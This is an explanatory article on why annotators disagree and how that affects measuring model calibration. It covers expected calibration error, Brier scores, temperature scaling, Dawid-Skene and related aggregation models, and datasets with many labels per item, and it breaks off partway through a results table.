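# Human label variation and the measurement of model calibration

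## Why annotators disagree and what calibration means

Developers train and test many machine-learning models on items that people have labelled, such as comments marked toxic or acceptable, photographs sorted by what they show, and pairs of sentences marked for whether the first implies the second. These people, called annotators, often label the same item differently. Suppose three of five annotators mark a comment toxic, two mark it acceptable, and a model has to give the probability that it is toxic. One could argue for a figure close to 1, since most annotators chose that label and the other two may have made mistakes, or for 0.6, the share who chose it. If the three and the two come from communities that read such comments differently, a single number may describe neither group. Whether an evaluator judges the model's probabilities trustworthy depends on which of these answers the evaluator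 considers correct.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake, as when a tired annotator misreads a comment or clicks the wrong button. Careful annotators also disagree when the instructions are incomplete, for example when they don't say whether quoting a slur counts as toxic. Sometimes the item lacks necessary information, as when a comment replies to a post that the annotators cannot see. Even two people who have read the same instructions and the whole thread may disagree about whether a joke demeans anyone, because they have different values and experience. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call these four sources error, ambiguity, impossibility and subjectivity. They add a fifth, identity, for labels that come from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system answering a question about human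 preferences. They based these categories on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had worked on annotation projects.

Distinguishing the causes of disagreement matters because they have different remedies. Retraining annotators helps with slips but does not fix a vague instruction. Harvey and colleagues cite a case in which annotation managers rejected, and therefore did not pay, large numbers of annotators because of low agreement, although the instructions or the items were more likely the cause of such widespread disagreement. The causes also interact. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, note that the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another.

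A single round of labels rarely shows why annotators disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) illustrates this with two annotators who each judge several factual claims twice. On the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, one answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, because only the first has the medical knowledge. On the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one answers "true" twice and the other answers "true" and then "false" because of fatigue or distraction. The second round alone would show the same split on both claims, with one "true" and one "false".

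Few projects ask annotators to label the same item twice. Harvey and colleagues report that 56 papers measured this kind of consistency, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. The inconsistency is large where researchers have measured it. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If those changes of answer were pure noise, two people with identical views would disagree just as often. But some of the changes probably come from items that are hard to judge, so they shouldn't all be attributed to carelessness.

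Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for "plausible variation in annotation". She assumes that people usually give their best judgment, and that their labels then differ because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people really do disagree, or more than one answer is correct. She excludes differences caused by slips of attention, which are errors. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. One of her examples is the reply "I'm just mad at my agent" to the question "Everything ok?", which an annotator could defensibly mark as either a yes or a no.

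Researchers agree less on the borderline cases of the definition than on its core. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a misunderstanding of the instructions as an error, which better guidelines can reduce. Xu and Jurgens observe that an underspecified task permits several valid interpretations, which would make some of the same labels valid variation instead of errors. Researchers also disagree on what to do about subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions and a refined set of labels, whereas *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* treats subjectivity as something annotation projects cannot and should not eliminate.

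### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies with which the predicted outcomes occur. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. For a classifier, meaning a model that sorts items into categories, the usual version concerns its confidence, the probability it gives to its top label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, offer the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true label and P̂ for the confidence, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

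P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks at the time were often poorly calibrated. A 110-layer image classifier's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while the two were close for a small network of an older design.

Their main measure was the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions:

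ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine images of cats, dogs and toads and five equal-width bins. Two bins are empty, and the other three have the following values.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
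|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average of the gaps is about 0.104, but this figure depends on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give about 0.18, or about 0.24 if the prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above instead of the one below.

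A low ECE also says little about whether a model is any use. Pavlovic describes a set of ten images, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero, and it cannot tell a cat from a toad. For this reason many researchers report a second measure alongside ECE, often the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, defined it as

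Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

where fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gives to category j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that category occurred and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 2 the worst possible. In Brier's example a forecaster gives ten forecasts of rain, it rains on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts score 0.19. Someone with no ability to tell one occasion from another would do best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. The model that always answers "cat" comes out at 0.46 if it splits its remaining probability correctly between dogs and toads, so the Brier score catches the weakness that ECE misses.

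Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Such a score is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an event's true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.48 (lower is better), a forecast of 0.9 has 0.66, and a forecast of 1 has 0.80.

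The best forecast for the toxic comment depends on which label the evaluator scores against. If the evaluator picks one of the five annotators' labels at random, the best forecast is 0.6, because three of the five are "toxic". If the evaluator uses the majority label, the outcome is always "toxic" and the best forecast is 1. The Brier score is strictly proper in both cases, so a model gets its best expected score by forecasting the true probability of whichever outcome the evaluator has chosen.

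When a trained model turns out to be miscalibrated, a common repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective for so simple a method. A neural classifier first computes a raw score zₖ for each label k, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before the conversion:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

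With two labels and logits of 2 and 0, the first label gets probability 0.88. Setting the temperature T to 2 lowers that to 0.73, and setting it to 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that makes the observed labels in a separate set of items most probable. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as using majority labels for this step.

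### The single correct label inside ECE

To compute a bin's accuracy, an evaluator has to mark each prediction right or wrong, so every item needs one correct label. The usual definition of ECE assumes that such a label exists. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) rejects this assumption for tasks on which people inherently disagree. When several annotators have labelled an item, the evaluator normally treats the majority label as correct. A prediction of "toxic" then counts as fully correct whether three of five annotators marked the comment toxic or all five did.

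The probability condition behind ECE is less restrictive than the way evaluators apply it. Guo and colleagues treat the true label as a random variable with some distribution given the item, and their formula allows that distribution to cover more than one label. The restriction to one label comes from using data with a single fixed label per item. A majority label is one of several references that an evaluator can compare predictions with.

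### Interchangeable annotators

An evaluator who turns the five labels into a share of 0.6 also assumes that the annotators are interchangeable, meaning that they are random draws from one pool and that knowing who gave a label adds no information. Statisticians call such labels exchangeable, because shuffling the annotators' names leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Baan and colleagues adopt the most common form of the assumption, in which all annotators draw their labels for an item independently from the same distribution. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, picture an urn for each item, with, say, eight orange balls and two blue ones, from which every annotator draws. They acknowledge that individual raters may differ systematically, but their model leaves this out by treating every label as anonymous.

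Differences of perspective break the assumption that annotators are interchangeable, and this shows once the same people label many items. Suppose the five annotators label ten comments, and exactly three of them vote "toxic" on each. Five people can form ten different trios. If the annotators are interchangeable, the trio that voted "toxic" on the first comment has a one-in-ten chance of doing so again on the second, and a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so on all nine remaining comments. If the same trio votes "toxic" every time, the annotators clearly differ in a lasting way in how they judge comments. The counts are three to two either way, so a dataset that publishes only counts cannot reveal this difference. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes a test based on this principle for the explanations that annotators write for their labels. In both datasets examined,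 the annotators' habits were more consistent than they would be if the annotators' names were shuffled.

For a single item, the assumption can hold even in a divided population, as long as nobody knows who is answering. If 90% of one half of the population would call the comment toxic, and 30% of the other half would, the chance that a randomly chosen person says "toxic" is 0.6. That is the right forecast for a stranger, but it is 0.3 too low for someone known to be in the first group and 0.3 too high for someone known to be in the second. The forecast also becomes wrong when the mix of annotators changes. If four in five come from the first group, the share who say "toxic" rises to 0.78, although nobody has changed their mind. Resnick and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this happens in practice, with algorithms that did well against labels from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and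 worse against labels from other pools.

Real annotators are less interchangeable on some tasks than on others. *NUTMEG* (2025) cites a finding that conservative annotators are less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. But Xu and Jurgens report that demographic attributes do not consistently explain who chose which label in tasks on word similarity, sentiment and inference between sentences. Annotators can also differ for reasons other than group membership. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation to individual reactions to particular items.

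### Three views of the target

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what a model's probability should match. In the first, each item has a latent true label that annotators report with errors, and the probability should be the chance that a given label, such as "toxic", is the true one. Dawid and Skene turned this account into a statistical model in 1979. In the second account, the probability should match the label distribution, which is the proportion of a whole population of annotators who would choose each label for the item. In the third, groups and individuals have their own label distributions, so a probability can be right or wrong only for a stated group or person.

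## The view that there is one correct label and annotators report it with errors

The case for a latent true label is strongest in tasks like cancer diagnosis, where the patient either has cancer or does not, however many radiologists agree. Doctors often disagree about a diagnosis, but a patient who asks for the chance of having a disease wants to know how likely the disease is, not what share of doctors would diagnose it. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) warn that recalibrating a model to annotators' agreement can make its probabilities worse, because the model then reproduces the annotators' errors.

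Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. Each reader detects it on the scans of 80% of the patients who have it and also reports it in 10% of those who don't. On average, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of the labels are positive. A model whose predictions average 10% matches the true rate but appears to predict too low when compared with the labels, and recalibrating it to them would raise its average to 17%. Labelling more scans makes the 17% estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 10%. A majority vote of three readers helps if they err independently, since the share of positive labels then falls to about 11.5%. It helps much less if all three misread the same scans.

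### The Dawid-Skene model

To correct for errors like these, an evaluator needs to know how often each annotator makes them. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates from patient records without knowing any patient's true response.

Their model starts with a prior, πc, the probability before anyone labels an item that its true label is c. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of giving each answer for each true label. An annotator who marks too many comments toxic has a high probability of answering "toxic" when the true label is "acceptable". *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly that an annotator's matrix stays the same from item to item. With K possible labels, the matrix has K(K − 1) free entries, so two labels need two numbers per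 annotator and five labels need twenty.

The model also assumes that annotators err independently. Once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer carries no information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and points out that it makes the model a naive Bayes classifier, with the annotators' answers as its inputs. If J annotators give the answers k₁ to k_J, the probability that the true label is c is

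P(c | k₁, …, k_J) = πc × Πⱼ hⱼ(kⱼ | c) / Σ_d [π_d × Πⱼ hⱼ(kⱼ | d)]

where hⱼ(k | c) is annotator j's probability of answering k when the truth is c. This is the posterior probability, meaning the probability after taking the answers into account.

The posterior can favour a label that most annotators rejected. Suppose labels 1 and 0 have equal priors, an expert is right 90% of the time on either label, and two novices are each right 60% of the time. The expert answers 1 and both novices answer 0. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is 1, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the truth is 0. The posterior for 1 is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80. Six such novices would have to answer 0 to make 0 the more probable label. If only 10% of items have true label 1, the original three answers give a posterior for 1 of 0.31.

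In practice nobody supplies the accuracies, and Dawid and Skene estimated them with expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates two steps. With two labels, let Aᵢⱼ be annotator j's label for item i, aⱼ the probability that this annotator answers 1 when the truth is 0, and bⱼ the probability of answering 1 when the truth is 1. The expectation step uses the current estimates of these rates to compute γᵢ, the posterior probability that item i has true label 1. The maximisation step then re-estimates the prior μ and the rates as if each item were partly a 1 and partly a 0:

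μ = (1/n) Σᵢ γᵢ

bⱼ = Σᵢ γᵢAᵢⱼ / Σᵢ γᵢ

aⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − γᵢ)Aᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − γᵢ)

An item with a posterior of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a true 1 and 0.2 of a true 0. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge.

Annotators' accuracy can be estimated without any correct answers, from how often they agree with each other. In the example, the expert agrees with each novice on 58% of items, and the novices agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent, people can agree more often than chance only if their labels track the correct ones, so the person the others agree with most is the most accurate. Suppose EM starts from the guess that all three have accuracy 0.7, and has a very large number of items. One round raises the expert's estimated accuracy to 0.705 and lowers the novices' to 0.681. A second round gives 0.712 and 0.670, and later rounds continue towards 0.9 and 0.6. Dawid and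 Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and each round does fit the data at least as well as the last. However, EM can stop at a solution that is only locally the best, so researchers usually run it from several starting points.

### What GLAD and MACE add

A confusion matrix describes annotators and leaves out how hard the items are, a gap that *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, filled it with a model called GLAD, for labels, abilities and difficulties. If annotator i has ability αᵢ and item j has easiness βⱼ, which is always positive, then

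P(annotator i labels item j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ))

In GLAD, an annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, and 62% of the time on one with easiness 0.25. On the hardest items, every annotator's accuracy approaches 50%. An annotator with negative ability reliably gives the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and GLAD reverses that person's labels.

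Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles. Online workers judged whether each smile was a genuine "Duchenne" smile, which involves a muscle around the eyes, and two certified experts supplied the reference labels. GLAD matched the experts' labels on 78% of the photographs, and majority vote matched them on 72%. In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators in this simulation as 25 to 1, but majority vote could err that often only if the ratio were reversed. The result therefore seems to describe a crowd with a few good annotators among many bad ones, which is where weighting annotators should help most.

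Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, used a simpler model of annotators than Dawid-Skene. They were concerned about online workers who click quickly to maximise their pay. In MACE, an annotator either copies the true label, with probability θ, or "spams", which means drawing an answer from a personal distribution that ignores the item. If an annotator always clicks the first option when spamming, that distribution puts all its probability on one label. MACE has as many parameters per annotator as there are labels, so a task with five labels needs five, while Dawid-Skene needs twenty. Hovy and colleagues preferred fewer parameters because a model with many can fit coincidences in the labels. However, MACE assumes that anyone who tries gets the right answer, which they admit is unrealistic.

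On 800 sentence pairs that annotators had marked for whether the first sentence implied the second, MACE recovered 93% of the expert labels and majority vote recovered 90%. The figures were 94% and 93% on a task about the order of events, and both methods reached 99% on a word-meaning task. MACE's θ was a better measure of an annotator's reliability than average agreement with the other annotators. On the sentence pairs, θ correlated at 0.91 with annotators' actual accuracy when Hovy and colleagues added prior assumptions about annotators, compared with 0.78 for average agreement.

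### Correcting the calibration error

Hanada and Futami use estimated error rates to measure a model's calibration to the true label without observing any true labels. They consider tasks with two labels and a model whose output is the probability of label 1. Take all the items to which the model gives some probability p, and let q be the unknown share of them that are truly 1. An annotator with rates a and b labels a share b of the true 1s, and a share a of the true 0s, as 1. The share of these items labelled 1 is therefore

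(1 − q)a + qb = a + (b − a)q

and solving for q gives

q = (share labelled 1 − a) / (b − a)

Since this formula is linear, an evaluator can apply it to each label A before averaging, which gives a corrected label:

U = (A − a) / (b − a)

For the readers described earlier, a is 0.1 and b is 0.8. A positive label becomes 1.29 and a negative one −0.14. Neither is a possible probability, but their average is correct: when 17% of labels are positive, the corrected labels average 0.10, which is the true rate of disease. Hanada and Futami put the corrected labels into the usual binned formula and call the result noise-corrected ECE:

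NC-ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |average U in Bₘ − average p in Bₘ|

With several annotators, U is a weighted average of their corrected labels.

When a and b are known, the correction needs only two conditions. First, the annotator must be informative, so that a and b differ. A small difference inflates the corrected labels and makes their average very noisy. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, for example, a positive label counts as 3 and a negative one as −2. Second, once the true label is fixed, the error rates must be the same at every value of p. This condition is easy to violate. For example, a blurred scan is hard for the readers and probably also gets a middling probability from the model, in which case readers err more often at middling values of p. GLAD has a difficulty parameter to account for such differences between items, but the correction has no equivalent.

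If the error rates are unknown, the labels must contain enough information to determine them, a condition statisticians call identification. The unknowns are two error rates for each annotator and the share of true 1s in each group of items. The annotators' answers provide one observable frequency for each independent response pattern.

| Labels available | Observable frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
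| One annotator | 1 | 3 |
| Two annotators | 3 | 5 |
| Two annotators, with items split into high and low model scores | 6 | 6 |
| Three annotators | 7 | 7 |

Equal counts are necessary here but not sufficient. Two informative annotators are enough if the two score groups contain different shares of true 1s and neither share is 0 or 1. Three informative annotators are enough without splitting the items by score. In both cases the annotators must err independently given the true label and the model's score. The evaluator must also assume that at least one specific annotator is right more often than chance, because swapping the two labels and reversing everyone's error rates would fit the data equally well.

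### Tests with simulated and human labels

Hanada and Futami first tested recalibration on four datasets about income, credit default, mortgages and health care. They trained six kinds of classifier on the original labels, then simulated two to four annotators by flipping those labels at fixed rates. They recalibrated each classifier with temperature scaling, Platt scaling and fixed bins, using either the simulated annotators' average votes or the corrected labels. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept, so unlike temperature scaling, it can shift every prediction in one direction. Fixed-bin recalibration replaces each prediction with the average label in its bin. The classifiers' average ECE against the original labels was 8.03 percentage points before recalibration. After recalibration, it was as follows.

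| Method | Fitted to average votes | Fitted to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 14.79 | 6.27 |
| Platt scaling | 12.04 | 2.51 |
| Fixed bins | 10.05 | 1.37 |

On average, every method made calibration worse when fitted to the votes and better when fitted to corrected labels. The two exceptions were both on the health-care data, where the error before recalibration was 10.65. Temperature scaling fitted to corrected labels raised it to 12.09, and fixed bins fitted to the votes lowered it slightly, to 10.56. The simulated annotators erred independently and at fixed rates, as the method assumes, so these experiments show how much the correction can gain under favourable conditions. The gain over a plain majority vote can be small. In a separate simulation with three fairly accurate annotators, two cases had a miscalibrated model, and in one of them ECE measured against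 the majority label was about as close to the true value as the corrected ECE.

Labels from real annotators are a harder test. CIFAR-10N is a set of 50,000 small photographs, each with an original label and three more from online workers. Hanada and Futami reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle" and took probabilities from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They estimated the workers' error rates from the workers' answers alone and used the original labels only for checking. The table shows the ECE in percentage points for fixed-bin recalibration.

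| Predictions | Against original labels | Against average votes | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| Recalibrated to average votes | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| Recalibrated to corrected labels | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |

Recalibrating to the votes almost eliminated the error against the votes but doubled the error against the original labels. Recalibrating to the corrected labels had the opposite effect. An evaluator with only the votes would have chosen the worse model. The noise-corrected ECE ranked the three sets of predictions correctly without using the original labels.

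Calling one model worse assumes that the original labels are the right reference, which is reasonable for this task. People don't hold different views on whether a truck is an animal, so most of the workers' disagreements are probably slips. The correction worked even though its assumptions were doubtful. Hanada and Futami cite an earlier finding that the errors in CIFAR-10N depend on what the image looks like, and each of their three "annotators" is a column of answers from many different workers. But the result comes from a single dataset with an easy distinction, and all the recalibrated models were tested on the same images, so it doesn't show that the correction would work on harder images or a medical task.

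### Whether inferred labels are calibrated

Dawid-Skene and similar methods produce probabilities, which need to be calibrated too if an evaluator uses them as a reference. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked this on 39 datasets with human annotators and known reference labels. They used the winning label's share of the votes as majority vote's confidence. Majority vote was underconfident, meaning its labels were right more often than the vote shares implied. Dawid-Skene, GLAD and CrowdFM (a neural network trained on synthetic crowds) were overconfident.

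| Aggregation method | ECE (percentage points) | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.98 | 10.64 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.58 | 5.88 |
| GLAD | 13.69 | 6.06 |
| CrowdFM | 12.50 | 4.26 |

Majority vote is underconfident because its confidence is the vote share, which estimates how often people choose a label rather than the probability that the label is correct. If a thousand annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the correct label gets about 70% of the votes on every item. The majority is then almost always right, but its confidence is only about 0.7. Singer and colleagues proved more generally that, as the crowd grows, a vote with fixed weights becomes calibrated only if the weighted average accuracy of the annotators approaches 100%.

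The posterior from a correct model does not have this problem. In the earlier example, the expert answers 1, both novices answer 0, and the posterior for 1 is 0.80. If the accuracies, the prior and the independence assumption are correct, the true label is 1 on 80% of the items with this pattern of answers. The same holds for every other pattern, so the posterior is calibrated by construction. Singer and colleagues prove this for any number of annotators and labels.

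The guarantee no longer holds when the model is wrong. Suppose five annotators are each right 70% of the time, the two labels are equally common, and all five answer 1. Dawid-Skene with the correct accuracies gives a posterior of 0.986 for label 1, because it counts the answers as five independent pieces of evidence. If four annotators copied the fifth, there is only one piece of evidence and the correct probability is 0.7. Annotators who share training, or who are misled by the same detail, are between these extremes, so the posterior is too confident for them as well.

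Shared errors may therefore explain part of the overconfidence that Singer and colleagues found. They did not test for this, but they list the independence assumption among their limitations. Badly estimated error rates are another likely cause. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item, Dawid-Skene's ECE was 5.44 points, less than half its overall average. This is consistent with more labels giving better estimates, though these datasets may also differ in other ways. On the sentence pairs that Hovy and colleagues used, majority vote had an ECE of about 17 points with human annotators but only about 2 with a crowd of eleven language models. Dawid-Skene's ECE with the language models was about 9. Shared errors could explain these results. If the models make many of the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same level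 of agreement among people, and the vote share is closer to the right confidence.

Temperature scaling more than halved the error of the three model-based methods but did little for majority vote. Averaging majority vote with Dawid-Skene before scaling reduced majority vote's error further, to 8.48 points, because the two methods err in opposite directions. Scaling alone worked better for Dawid-Skene. Both corrections need some items with known true labels, which evaluators who rely on inferred labels tend to lack.

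### Shared views that look like errors

The independence assumption also fails when annotators share a view. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators come from one community and 20 from another, and the two communities disagree about 40% of the comments. Every annotator is careful and answers according to their community's view. A model with one true label per comment will tend to treat the larger community's view as the truth. By that standard, members of the smaller community are right 60% of the time, the same rate as the novices in the earlier example, so the model gives their labels little weight. On a disputed comment, it can assign a probability near 1 to an answer that a fifth of careful annotators reject.

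*NUTMEG* presents a model with a separate true label for each group of annotators. In a simulated pool with a minority view, MACE's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG's.

The smaller community can still be detected in the data, because its members agree with one another more often than annotators who err independently. Three novices who err independently on 40% of items would all be wrong together on 0.4³ = 6.4% of them, whereas three members of the smaller community depart from the majority view together on 40%. An evaluator can look for this excess agreement only if enough people label the same items. With three annotators, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven observable frequencies, which leaves none for checking the assumption that errors are independent. Four annotators supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns,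 so the assumption can be tested.

A failed test shows that the annotators' departures from the inferred truth are linked, but not why. Three radiologists who learned the same mistaken rule would produce the same pattern as three people who share a view of what is offensive. A biopsy can settle who was right about a scan, but there may be no such check for a disputed comment, and the inferred truth then depends on whom the project recruited. If 80 of the 100 annotators came from the other community, the same procedure would tend to give the opposite answer on every disputed comment. Hanada and Futami therefore limit their method to tasks with one meaningful outcome, where disagreement reflects imperfect measurement "rather than equally valid alternative labels".

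## The view that the target is how a population of annotators divides

Many questions differ from a diagnosis in that only people's judgments settle the answer. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gave 100 people a sentence about a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute and asked whether it implies that the person is falling to safety. Fifty said it does, and fifty said it neither implies this nor rules it out. Both readings are reasonable, so a model that puts 0.99 on one of them would misinform anyone who wants to know how people understand the sentence. On the population view, a model's probability for a label should equal the share of people who would choose it, so the right probability for each of these answers is 0.5.

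Developers can train a model towards this target by replacing each item's single label with its label distribution, also called a soft label. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. If a share p_c of people choose label c and the model gives it probability q_c, the expected penalty for a randomly chosen person's label is

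−Σ_c p_c log q_c

which is lowest when q equals p. When 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.67 and a forecast of 0.99 has 1.85. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, argued on these grounds that the majority label is the best training target only for items on which nobody would choose anything else.

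Peterson and colleagues wrote about photographs, each of which shows a particular kind of object. They treated the share of people who chose each label as a good estimate of what a blurry image might show. Such an estimate can be wrong, for instance if many people mistake a certain kind of blurry deer for a horse. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the label distribution is itself the correct target, not an estimate of something else. Mistakes like the one about the deer can't refute this claim, but it covers only legitimate disagreement, and someone has to decide which disagreement is legitimate.

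### Two datasets with many labels per item

Testing the population view requires enough labels per item to estimate the share of annotators who would choose each category. Peterson and colleagues collected them for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. Each of 2,571 online workers classified 200 images. After dropping 14 workers who did badly on obvious images, the researchers released the remaining 511,400 labels, about 51 per image, as CIFAR-10H. They had picked CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, since people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of such different things. Even so, most of the uncertainty came from about 30% of the images.

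Nie and colleagues did the same for language with ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For 3,113 items, annotators judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 1,532, they choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. The sentence pairs come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and Nie and colleagues used only pairs for which three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label.

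The 100 new labels produced a different majority from the original five on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of the original five annotators had accepted that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that this doesn't follow. People disagree more often on the ChaosNLI pairs than on ordinary data because of how Nie and colleagues selected the pairs. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the full MNLI development set.

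The shares were much more stable. Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of annotators for another 100 labels on each of 200 items from each part of the dataset. They compared the two groups using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The distance was 0.06 for the SNLI pairs and 0.07 for the MNLI pairs, while the best of nine language models trained on single labels scored 0.22 and 0.31. A model could therefore get much closer to the shares than these did. But a stable share can still consist of errors, as it would if a second set of equally fallible readers labelled the scans in the earlier example.

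### Why a perfect predictor of the shares fails ECE

Baan and colleagues start from a requirement: a model that predicts every item's label distribution exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. ECE computed with majority labels violates it. Such a model always gives the majority label its highest probability, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence is the majority's share of the votes, which is below 1 wherever people disagree. The gap in each bin is then 1 minus the average confidence, and over all items

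ECE = 1 − average majority share

On a set of comments that all split annotators 60 to 40, the model's ECE would be 0.40, even though it predicts the split correctly.

Baan and colleagues checked this on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, using the observed shares as the perfect predictor's output. The perfect predictor's ECE was 0.25, which means the majority label had three quarters of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI's single labels, had a lower ECE of 0.14, although it chose the majority label on only 74% of the items. RoBERTa also scored better on a variant of ECE that checks every label separately, with 0.10 against the perfect predictor's 0.16.

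Someone who thinks the majority label is the right answer would reject the opening requirement, because on that view the best forecast is 1 and the penalty is appropriate. Singer and colleagues treat the same gap as underconfidence in majority voting. The perfect predictor would pass if the evaluator scored it against the label of one randomly chosen annotator per item. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator who wants vote shares from a model cannot check them against majority labels, not that ECE is broken in general.

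Even with randomly chosen annotators, a model that gave every majority label on the SNLI pairs 0.75 would have an ECE of about zero, like the earlier model that always answered "cat". Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model's probabilities f with the observed shares π on each item separately, in three ways. Their entropy error is

EntCE = H(f) − H(π), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy, H, is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels have equal amounts, so a negative error means that the model is more certain than people are. The ranking score, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as people do. The strictest measure is the distribution error, which is the total variation distance between the two:

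DistCE = ½ Σ_c |f_c − π_c|

Suppose people divide 50%, 40% and 10% between "implies", "neither" and "contradicts", and a model gives these labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The model ranks the majority label first but reverses the order of the other two. Its entropy error is −0.14 (with natural logarithms) and its distribution error is 0.3. A model that gave 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would have an entropy error of zero, because its probabilities are as spread out as people's labels, but its distribution error would be 0.4, because it gives the most probability to the label people chose least.

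Baan and colleagues obtained the following results on the SNLI pairs. The entropy row averages the size of the error and ignores its sign.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Observed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
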